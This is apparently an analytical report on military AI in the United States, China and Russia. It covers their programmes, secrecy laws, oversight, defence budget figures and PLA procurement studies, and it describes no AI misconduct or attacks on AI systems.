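# Military AI in the United States, China and Russia: funding, facilities, secrecy and the limits of outside verification

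## The three programmes and how state secrecy works

Military AI is software, mostly built on machine learning, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to analyse information, direct operations, steer vehicles and weapons, and do office work. The United States, China and Russia each have a large programme and keep much of it secret. That secrecy makes it hard to tell whether anyone inside the state is checking the work, and harder still for a rival government to judge whether what it hears about the programme is true.

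The three states publish very different amounts of information. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) publishes strategy memos, press releases and budget books. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes a good deal of doctrine but little about particular systems. Russia's defence ministry publishes less than either. American programmes are therefore much easier to describe, but this is not evidence that they are larger.

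### What military AI covers

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered seven projects in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new tactics. Agent Network develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons within hours. Project Grant relates to deterrence, but its one-line description is too vague to show what is being built. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are for office work and general use. Hegseth put further "special initiatives" in a classified annex, so the public list is incomplete.

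Intelligence analysis and targeting overlap. A vision model marks a vehicle in drone footage, an analyst confirms it, and a commander's staff can then use the same record to choose what to strike. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, supports both tasks. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and the merging of intelligence. Cyber operations are a separate use with separate staff. US Cyber Command has its own AI chief, and *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026) reports that Ronzelle Green took over the post in September 2026. Autonomous vehicles, chiefly drones, are also a separate use, because their software has to run on board, often without a link to a data centre.

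Of the military uses of AI whose users outsiders can count, office work has the most. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, is open to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put its users at almost 1.7 million by July. Many of its tasks are routine. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the portal's version of ChatGPT helps with planning documents, logistics and travel forms. Outsiders can learn little about the role of AI in combat from user counts like these.

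Companies usually train the large language models behind such tools for the commercial market, and the Pentagon then contracts for them. Hegseth's January memo requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" and sets a target of putting new models into service within 30 days of their public release. Each model then needs a security authorisation, which the Pentagon grades by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and GenAI.mil's chatbots are authorised at that level. Level 6 is for secret data, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for networks above that. For classified use, engineers install a copy of the model on servers inside the closed network, and the military connects it to its own data and tools.

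In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply AI at Levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the list after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use. A month later President Trump made the use of commercial AI general policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), military and intelligence agencies adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out an off-the-shelf product. The same model can fill in a travel form or help plan a strike, so outsiders who study the public version can learn roughly what the military's copy can do, but almost nothing about what the military does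 with it.

### The United States

The American programme in its present form began with Project Maven. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo creating a small team to turn the Pentagon's mass of data into usable intelligence. The team first worked on drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts faced millions of hours of footage, and the team began with software to identify 38 classes of object, according to an article on the Department of War website. Work wanted the algorithms integrated into existing programmes in 90-day sprints, with monthly reports to him. Maven has since grown from labelling video into the command platform described above. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set the aim of an "AI-first" force, and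 in September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term does not reflect a new level of technology. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force for coordinating federal AI policy that has no troops.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees its central AI office. In January, the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* grouped that office with the department's other research and innovation bodies. Cameron Stanley runs the office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office and now the Super Intelligence Office. He headed Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, according to CDO Magazine. Less is public about who works under him. By late November the office's website named only Stanley and a deputy, Andy Mapes, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent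 who was in charge of the Maven Smart System.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the forces, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). An official quoted in Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026) said that Owen West, who heads the office that buys unmanned systems, is helping to build the command and answers directly to Hegseth. The Super Intelligence Force is outside the Pentagon. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, Michael is a member, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

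### China

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan called for military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons, as the coming form of war. In April 2024 Xi Jinping, China's leader, dissolved the force that had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare and set up separate forces for aerospace, cyberspace and information support. On 30 July 2026 he told a session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Varma, 2026, *Enhance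 use of AI to develop intelligent military*). A speech like this sets a direction for officials, but it is weak evidence of how many systems are in service or how well they work.

The Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, holds command, but it is now nearly empty. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the commission's vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. This left only two of the seven men who had formed the commission in 2022, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline-inspection officer who has never commanded troops in the field (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). So Xi directs the work, and outsiders have trouble naming anyone between him and the people who carry it out.

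Under PLA doctrine, AI may sort data and draft options, but a human commander makes the final decision and bears the responsibility. To measure how often the PLA's official newspaper repeats this, Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. Articles that asserted the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI in general grew a little more slowly over the same years, from 967 articles to 2,513. The newspaper prints only what the commission authorises, so Lim treats the counts as a measure of the institution's official position. The counts do not show what officers do with the software in an exercise or a crisis.

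### Russia

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In 2018 the defence ministry opened Era, a research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea whose subjects include AI. In 2019 Putin approved a largely civilian national AI strategy, and in 2022 the ministry set up a department for developing AI technology. It has since added a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Putin directs this work through the ministry as supreme commander-in-chief, and in May 2024 he appointed Andrei Belousov, an economist, to run the ministry. The ministry has disclosed little about the AI department's staff or projects. Much of what outsiders know about the department comes from officials' remarks to state media, and those officials have good reason to make the work sound advanced.

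### How classification works

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret. In the United States the basic rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with written authority to classify must judge that disclosure could damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The information must also be under the government's control and concern a listed subject, such as military plans, weapons systems or intelligence methods. Anyone who later copies the classified information into another document must carry the marking over. Large programmes have a guide that sets the classification level for each fact, so the name of a targeting system can be public while its error rate is secret.

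The official also chooses one of three American classification levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists in its account of the Pentagon's AI deals as confidential, secret and top secret. The order ties each level to the harm that officials expect from a leak: "damage" for confidential, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret.

To read classified material, a person must hold a clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the need-to-know rule, someone with a top secret clearance may read only the top secret files that their job requires. An engineer who maintains a language model on a classified network may therefore have no right to see the operation that others are using the model to plan.

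The Pentagon can put its most sensitive projects in special access programmes, which are open only to people on an approved list and add to the ordinary secrecy rules. The government does not admit that some of these programmes exist, and tells only a few members of Congress about them. Intelligence agencies similarly protect their sources and methods by dividing information into compartments. Staff may handle compartmented material only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which can be a room or a whole building. Security officials accredit each SCIF after checking its walls, locks, alarms and wiring, and visitors leave their phones outside.

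The same logic applies to computers. The Pentagon keeps secret data on one network and top secret intelligence on another, both separate from the public internet. An air-gapped network, in the strict sense, has no connection to the internet, so new software or a new model has to come in through a controlled transfer. An AI company can watch for misuse on its commercial service and withdraw a feature overnight, but inside a closed network it generally sees only what the government lets it see. Trump's June memorandum also requires contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system without government approval.

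Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Enforcing that ban falls almost entirely to people with clearances, because nobody else can read the files.

China and Russia classify secrets on similar scales, but "top secret" is the highest level in China and the middle level in Russia.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Law on Guarding State Secrets (1988, revised 2024) | Law on State Secrets (1993) |
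| Levels, highest first | Top secret, secret, confidential | Top secret, highly secret, secret | Of special importance, top secret, secret |
| Usual time limit | 10 years, or up to 25; longer for exempt material | 30, 20 or 10 years, by level | 30 years, with extensions |

The American and Chinese rules differ most in scope. The American order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It doesn't cover a model that a company trains for its own customers, however powerful, though other laws make narrow exceptions for matters such as nuclear weapons data. Chinese state secrets can concern defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and the affairs of political parties. The Central Military Commission writes the detailed rules for the PLA. The 2024 revision added "work secrets", information below the level of a state secret whose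 release would still harm an agency's work. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, goes further and covers any documents or data "related to national security and interests", with or without a secrecy marking. A researcher who collects Chinese military purchasing notices can hardly know in advance which ones these laws cover.

Russia's secrecy law looks narrower on paper. It covers military, foreign-policy, economic and intelligence information, and it bars officials from classifying some subjects, including disasters, the state of the environment and lawbreaking by state bodies. But since 2021 the Federal Security Service has kept a list of unclassified military subjects, and the state can register people as foreign agents if they gather information on those subjects for foreign recipients. Collecting open information about the Russian armed forces can therefore be dangerous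 even when it is lawful to publish.

### Oversight and external verification

Oversight here means checking by a state's own bodies, such as auditors, inspectors general (watchdogs inside government departments), legislatures and courts. It need not be democratic, and it includes the discipline inspectors who investigate Chinese generals for corruption and disloyalty. External verification means checking by another state, an international body or the public.

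The Pentagon's agreements with the eight AI companies show how a programme can have domestic oversight without outside verification. In July 2026 the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, sent the Pentagon its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which raised concerns about the agreements, including how little Congress and the public hear about the way the military uses these tools. The Pentagon can answer a letter badly or late, but Congress also controls the money, and the Pentagon's inspector general has cleared staff who can ask for the records themselves. By contrast, Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the limits on American military AI, takes its account of the same agreements from the Pentagon's own statement of 1 May, down to the phrase "lawful operational use". If the inspector general read every log on the classified networks and found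 that each use had been lawful, the United States would have thorough oversight of the programme, but Beijing would still have to rely on the American government's account.

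## What published budgets show about funding

Of the three governments, only the American one publishes a budget with separate lines for military AI. The most detailed example is the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Its largest AI items depend on a special bill that Congress has not passed and may never pass. China and Russia publish defence totals, but no one can work out from them how much goes to AI.

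### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, 44% more than Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). About $1.1 trillion is discretionary funding, which Congress provides each year in appropriations acts. The other $350 billion is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide through a different law. The Pentagon lists $102.5 billion of the mandatory funding under technology and autonomy in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

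| Item | Request, $ billion | Budget line in the attachment | Refers to a higher classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Research: Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Yes |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 | Procurement and operations, over three lines | No |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Research: Multi-Domain Joint Operations | Yes |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | 0.5 | Research: Alpha-1 Development Activities | No |

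Much of the $53.6 billion in drone money would not buy AI. The Pentagon wants $14.4 billion for defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites, and $13.5 billion for a supply network of leased sites and container platforms. Another $16.9 billion would buy unmanned vehicles, and $4.3 billion would pay for operators, exercises and upkeep. The item closest to AI is "Collaborative Autonomy", at $4.5 billion, for the software and control systems that let machines work together. The Pentagon describes the total as a multi-year investment, so it does not represent one year's spending on drones.

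Sovereign AI Infrastructure is mainly about computing power. The Pentagon complains that its units buy clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI) separately, as needs arise. It wants a shared system with regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States. These would support a core for training models and operations based alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or function. The plan also includes small containerised computing units for the field. The government would own most of this, though the request also covers some facilities that contractors would own and run.

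Two smaller figures for the same programme are also in circulation. One is $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", which DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes as a plan for secure data centres and the supercomputers to fill them. The other is $4.2 billion in procurement. The line-item attachment at the back of the Pentagon's overview explains how they fit together, because it splits the $46.0 billion into three entries:

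- $29.5 billion in procurement for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, on a line called only "Major Equipment, OSD"
- $4.2 billion in procurement for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks
- $12.3 billion in operations money for the same agency

The attachment doesn't use the name "AI Arsenal", but the amount and purpose match the first entry. The AI Arsenal is therefore part of the $46.0 billion, and adding the two together counts $29.5 billion twice. Searching the procurement tables for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure" would undercount the programme, because only the $4.2 billion procurement line, less than a tenth of the total, has that title.

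The same generic line also contains $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund. DefenseScoop says the AI Arsenal money also pays for this fund, but the attachment lists the fund separately, under the defence industrial base. A budget line's title sometimes doesn't make clear what the money buys, even when nothing about the line is secret.

The two items that refer readers to a higher classification come to $56.0 billion, or 55% of the section. That share overstates the secrecy, because both amounts are public and the drone item has a public breakdown. The Pentagon discloses much less about AI-Enabled Deterrence, saying only that the $2.4 billion will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Hegseth's January strategy included a deterrence project, Project Grant, but the budget overview does not link it to this item. The infrastructure item has no classification note, but the overview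 gives no sites, chip counts or completion dates for it either.

### From a request to money spent

A budget request is a proposal from the president. Congress then considers two kinds of bill. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and recommends amounts for each programme, but it "does not provide funding", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). An appropriations act gives the Pentagon legal authority to commit money. The Pentagon obligates the money when it signs a contract or places an order, and the Treasury pays later, sometimes after several years. Headlines about military AI often fail to distinguish between these stages, although the amount requested can be reduced, even to zero, before any money is paid.

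The Pentagon hopes to get its $350 billion in mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The armed services committees, rather than the appropriations committees, write the defence provisions in a reconciliation bill. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April that the department had used the mandatory request for one-time increases and wanted "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds".

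That flexibility makes the money harder to follow. Congress used reconciliation in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for national defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law funded broad purposes and particular weapons without assigning the money to the usual accounts, and that Congress issued no explanatory report tying each provision to a budget line. If Congress funded Sovereign AI Infrastructure the same way, the public might know less about the approved programme than about the proposed one.

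According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. The sum in a signed law can therefore be a poor estimate of what the military bought that year. The Pentagon's records of past spending are also imperfect, as it has never passed a full financial audit.

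### What Congress has done with the request

By early September the House had passed its version of the NDAA, and the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had each approved a bill. All three bills included the full $1 billion in discretionary money that the Pentagon requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the drone organisation. None included an amount for the AI Arsenal, because the bills deal with the discretionary request and the Pentagon had asked for the whole $29.5 billion as mandatory money.

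The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit the drone group's funds and the defense secretary's travel money until the Pentagon hands over reports required by earlier defense authorization acts.

In November the Senate's appropriators went further and moved some of the mandatory request into regular funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the amount at nearly $69 billion. The committee objected to paying for continuing needs with one-time money. Its main example was a request for $43.4 billion in one-time funding to start multi-year munitions contracts, an approach the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms" in its explanatory statement. It also pointed out that the stopgap budgets Congress passes when it misses its deadline extend regular appropriations but not programmes funded through reconciliation.

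The transfer did not increase the regular budget. The committee recommended $1,072.70 billion, about $25 million less than the administration had requested for the same activities. That total includes $92 billion the committee added for its own priorities, so it must have cut about as much from the rest of the request. Some of that reduction comes from paying for several warships in instalments.

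Very little of the $69 billion appears to be for AI. The committee's summary lists $40.6 billion for new multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If the munitions contracts are the ones in the original request, which seems likely, these four items total about $59 billion. That leaves at most about $10 billion for everything else, so the bill cannot have moved all of the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion across, let alone the whole $46.0 billion. The $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group is the clearest overlap with AI, and it is less than 6% of the mandatory drone request.

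The rest depends on the reconciliation bill, whose prospects are poor. On 12 November Trump again urged Republicans to pass the $350 billion package, and Hegseth called that sum the minimum the Pentagon needed. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, describes the full request as a long shot and reports that some Pentagon officials were already working with committees on a smaller budget. A week later Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), a summary of Breaking Defense's coverage, quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". Rogers thought that any smaller bill would have to cover the defence budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. AI data centres would then compete for money with war costs the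 Pentagon has already incurred.

The work would continue even if the package failed. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that without the money the department would "make other trade-offs" and give up some expensive conventional weapons for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Data centres are harder to fund this way because nobody has built them yet and they have no regular budget line of comparable size.

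Much of the AI that commanders already use doesn't appear in the budget as AI. Most command software is a recurring service, which the Pentagon pays for from the operations and maintenance accounts that also cover training, repairs and flying hours. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that the war with Iran drained those accounts just as Trump was ordering faster adoption of AI. The White House's emergency request in June included $67.1 billion for defence but no dedicated line for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no list of what that would buy. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and openly wants Congress to add such a line. Regardless of that interest, a headquarters can come to rely on AI without any AI entry in the published budget.

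### How classified American spending fits into the budget

The United States discloses more about the size of its classified spending than about what the money buys. The Pentagon's public procurement and research tables include lines labelled "Classified Programs", with an amount and no description. Other secret projects are listed under a code name or a bland title. All these amounts count towards the published total for the account, so a reader can work out the Air Force's full research budget but not what a large part of it is for.

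Cleared members of Congress and their staff receive the details in separate books. The committees record their decisions on these programmes in classified annexes, and the yearly appropriations act gives its annex legal force. The two AI-related notes about a "higher classification" in the mandatory request point to these classified documents.

The government publishes intelligence spending as two annual totals, one for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and other agencies, and one for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces. For fiscal 2024 Congress provided $76.5 billion for the first and $29.8 billion for the second, together equal to about 12% of that year's national defence budget. Much of the National Intelligence Program's money is in the Pentagon's budget, including in Air Force lines for funds that the service passes on to other agencies.

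That 12% is not the classified share of American defence spending. It leaves out secret weapons programmes outside the intelligence budget and includes intelligence money spent on ordinary things such as salaries and buildings. No official figure combines secret weapons spending with intelligence spending, and neither intelligence total has a public AI component. The Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its weapons analysis. Adding up the visible AI budget lines therefore gives an incomplete total, with no way to tell how much is missing.

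### China's single defence figure

China's government announces its defence budget at the national legislature's annual session in March. The 2026 budget is about 1.91 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), an increase of 7%. The announcement gives almost no detail beyond the total. China's 2019 defence white paper divided 2017 spending into personnel (31%), training and maintenance (28%) and equipment (41%). AI spending could fall under all three categories, for example as a data scientist's pay, a simulator or a drone.

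The official budget leaves out several things that other countries usually count as military spending:

- most of the cost of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, and of the coast guard, which belongs to it
- many payments to retired and demobilised soldiers
- part of military research and development
- some military construction

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles the most widely used figures on world military spending, starts from China's official defence budget and adds an estimate for each item of military spending outside it. SIPRI can use relevant civilian budget lines where China publishes them, but otherwise has to infer the amounts from older data or related spending. Its total for 2024 was $314 billion, compared with an official budget of about $231 billion.

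The Pentagon also starts with the official figure and adds what it believes is missing, but it does not publish its full calculations. Its December 2024 report to Congress estimated that China was spending 40% to 90% more than it announced, for a total of about $330 billion to $450 billion. Some estimates are far higher. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated $711 billion for 2022 after adding more items and adjusting for the lower cost of labour and goods in China. Most of the disagreement is about method. Converting yuan at the market exchange rate gives a much lower figure than estimating what the same soldiers and ships would cost in the United States.

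The uncertainty over Chinese research and development spending matters most for AI, because new military AI probably gets much of its money from research budgets, including those of universities and state-owned firms. Outsiders have less evidence for estimating this part of Chinese spending than for any other. They also cannot calculate what share of China's military budget is classified, because the government does not publish a detailed list of unclassified items to subtract from the total.

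### Russia's closed budget

Russia's 2026 budget, which Putin signed in November 2025, set aside about 12.9 trillion roubles for "national defence". That was around $160 billion at the exchange rate of the time and some 29% of planned federal spending. It was slightly less than the 13.5 trillion planned for 2025. The budget set aside another 3.9 trillion in a separate chapter for national security and law enforcement.

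These totals leave out some military costs and mix others together. Julian Cooper, an economist who studies Russian military spending for SIPRI, adds items from other chapters of the budget, such as military pensions, housing and the national guard. For 2025 Cooper put planned military spending at 15.5 trillion roubles, or 7.2% of Russia's economic output. That is about 2 trillion roubles more than the defence chapter alone, but it still leaves out bank loans the state has steered to arms manufacturers and some of the recruitment bonuses regional governments pay.

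Russia does allow outsiders to estimate how much of its federal budget is secret. The budget law gives total spending, but its annexes itemise only the open part. Analysts add up the open items and subtract:

closed share = (total spending − sum of open items) ÷ total spending

They can do the same for a single chapter when the government publishes the chapter's full total in its explanatory papers. For the 2025 budget, the closed share was roughly 30%, or 12 to 13 trillion roubles, compared with less than a fifth in 2021. The method is sound, but it works best on planned spending, because since 2022 the finance ministry has withheld much of the detailed data on actual spending that analysts once used to check whether the government followed its plans.

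Closed spending only partly overlaps with military spending. It includes money for the security services and some support for industry, while soldiers' pensions and other military costs appear in the open part of the budget. The rise since 2021 almost certainly reflects the war in Ukraine, but the closed share doesn't show whether any of the money goes to AI, since a secret budget line could pay for a targeting algorithm or for artillery shells.

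### Why AI totals mislead

The American request alone gives several totals for AI, depending on what is counted. The two project lines with "AI" in their names, excluding Sovereign AI Infrastructure, come to $2.9 billion. Adding that infrastructure brings the total to $48.9 billion. The whole technology and autonomy section comes to $102.5 billion, 35 times the smallest figure. None of these totals includes AI software bought with operations money, or the AI inside fighters, satellites and missile defences that the Pentagon lists under other headings.

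Comparisons over time have the same flaw. The Pentagon said that its fiscal 2025 request included $1.8 billion for AI. A year later it highlighted $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, and the year after that came the $102.5 billion section. This increase of more than fiftyfold in two years includes some real growth, or at least growth the Pentagon wants, but the categories also widened from AI projects to drones, then to drone defences and data centres. Most of the $102.5 billion is also unfunded.

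No Chinese figure is comparable to any of these. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from public contracts that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. The ratio between the $102.5 billion American figure and this estimate, more than 60 to one, is not a reliable measure of relative spending. The Chinese estimate is several years old, counts only certain purchases and leaves out secret ones, while the American figure is a budget request that includes shipping containers. There is no credible total for Russia, even a partial one.

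Currency conversion also distorts comparisons. Market exchange rates understate how much local labour a rouble or yuan buys, whether programmers or soldiers. Adjusting for domestic prices helps with wages, but it would mislead for advanced chips, which trade internationally and which Chinese and Russian buyers often can't get at the ordinary price. An AI programme needs both people and chips, and none of the three governments publishes how its spending is split between them.

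In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for frontier AI. Investors and customers had already paid most of the cost of the models, so a modest contract could give the military access to technology that cost billions to develop. Under military-civil fusion, the PLA can also draw on work funded by Chinese companies and civilian ministries. A ranking of military AI budgets would leave out this outside funding in both countries, and the amounts left out would probably differ.

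Total military spending is easier to compare, because SIPRI tries to apply one definition to every country. Its figures for 2024 are $997 billion for the United States, $314 billion for China and $149 billion for Russia. They are good evidence that the United States spends the most overall at market exchange rates. Ranking the three countries by military AI spending would also require knowing what share of the total each spends on AI. If China's share were between 1% and 10%, for example, it would have spent between $3 billion and $31 billion on AI in 2024, and its published budget does not show which end of that range is more likely.

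## What purchasing records and research papers show about China

China's budget doesn't show what the PLA spends on AI, but PLA units advertise many of their smaller purchases, and researchers at military universities publish papers. These documents are the most detailed public evidence about the Chinese programme. They reveal much more about what the PLA wants and who supplies it than about what it has in service.

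### How a PLA tender works

To buy something openly, a PLA unit posts a request for proposals describing the product and the terms. Some units first post a request for comments so suppliers can respond to draft requirements. Companies, universities and institutes then bid. After choosing a winner, the unit publishes an award notice that names it, usually gives the price, and lists only the three most competitive bids. Many of these notices appear on the PLA's own procurement websites, including one for weapons and equipment that opened in 2015.

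The PLA also buys through invitation-only competitions and from single suppliers, and it keeps classified purchases off the open internet. A small public contract can lead to this less visible work, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). That helps explain why thousands of organisations bid for small contracts.

Some of the public requests describe sensitive work in surprising detail. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) think the PLA includes this detail to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, which would not otherwise know what it needs.

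Both studies come from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which writes for American policymakers, and both advise them on how to respond to China. CSET's researchers therefore have a professional interest in showing that the PLA's work matters, although they are open about the gaps in their data.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used more language models to extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They included notices for anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from vision models to logistics systems and virtual reality.

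Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study's detailed analysis covers the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent companies' totals.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Disclosed value, $ million | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | $747,000 |
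| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors (companies that do not report state ownership) won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the disclosed money. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state defence firm, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on the study's average price and the share of notices that gave no price.

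These records show that military-civil fusion has brought in many fairly young companies. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Sichuan Tengden, which makes the TB-001 combat drone, won six. Its sale of that drone to the PLA Rocket Force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons platform.

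A "nontraditional" company can still have ties to the state. Two regional governments invested in Tengden, and its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute. The label depends on what companies say about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of them have indirect or hidden state ties. The study also does not establish whether Beijing's fusion policy brought these firms into military work. China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway, and because the dataset begins in 2023, it cannot show how much business such firms had before the policy.

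Foreign partners face a similar problem with universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, as expected given their known links to defence companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military ties, had listed East China Normal University as low risk, but the university won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

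The study's evidence on competition is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state firms, and the study presents this as a challenge to the belief that state firms face little competition. But the rates cover only organisations that had won at least twice, which excludes companies that bid repeatedly and never won. The notices also leave out every bid below the top three.

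The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. That is a sixth of CSET's 2021 estimate of $1.6 billion, but the two studies counted different things, so spending has not necessarily fallen. In the newer data, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study reports it as 16%.

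### What the PLA asks for

Award notices contain little detail about the product, so Probasco and colleagues used requests for proposals instead. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later work. They did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks at once. The study can therefore show that the PLA wants a particular capability, but not what share of its effort goes into it.

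Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests options to commanders. The PLA sees these systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One notice was for software to predict how international events would develop, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These requests are compatible with the doctrine that a human commander makes the final decision, but they cannot show how often an officer would reject the software's advice.

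Most of the targeting requests dealt with finding, locating and tracking objects, and a few with assessing damage after a strike. The PLA showed particular interest in areas where the United States has an advantage. It wanted better ways to detect ships and submarines, and algorithms to work out satellites' orbits. It also asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and, separately, for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

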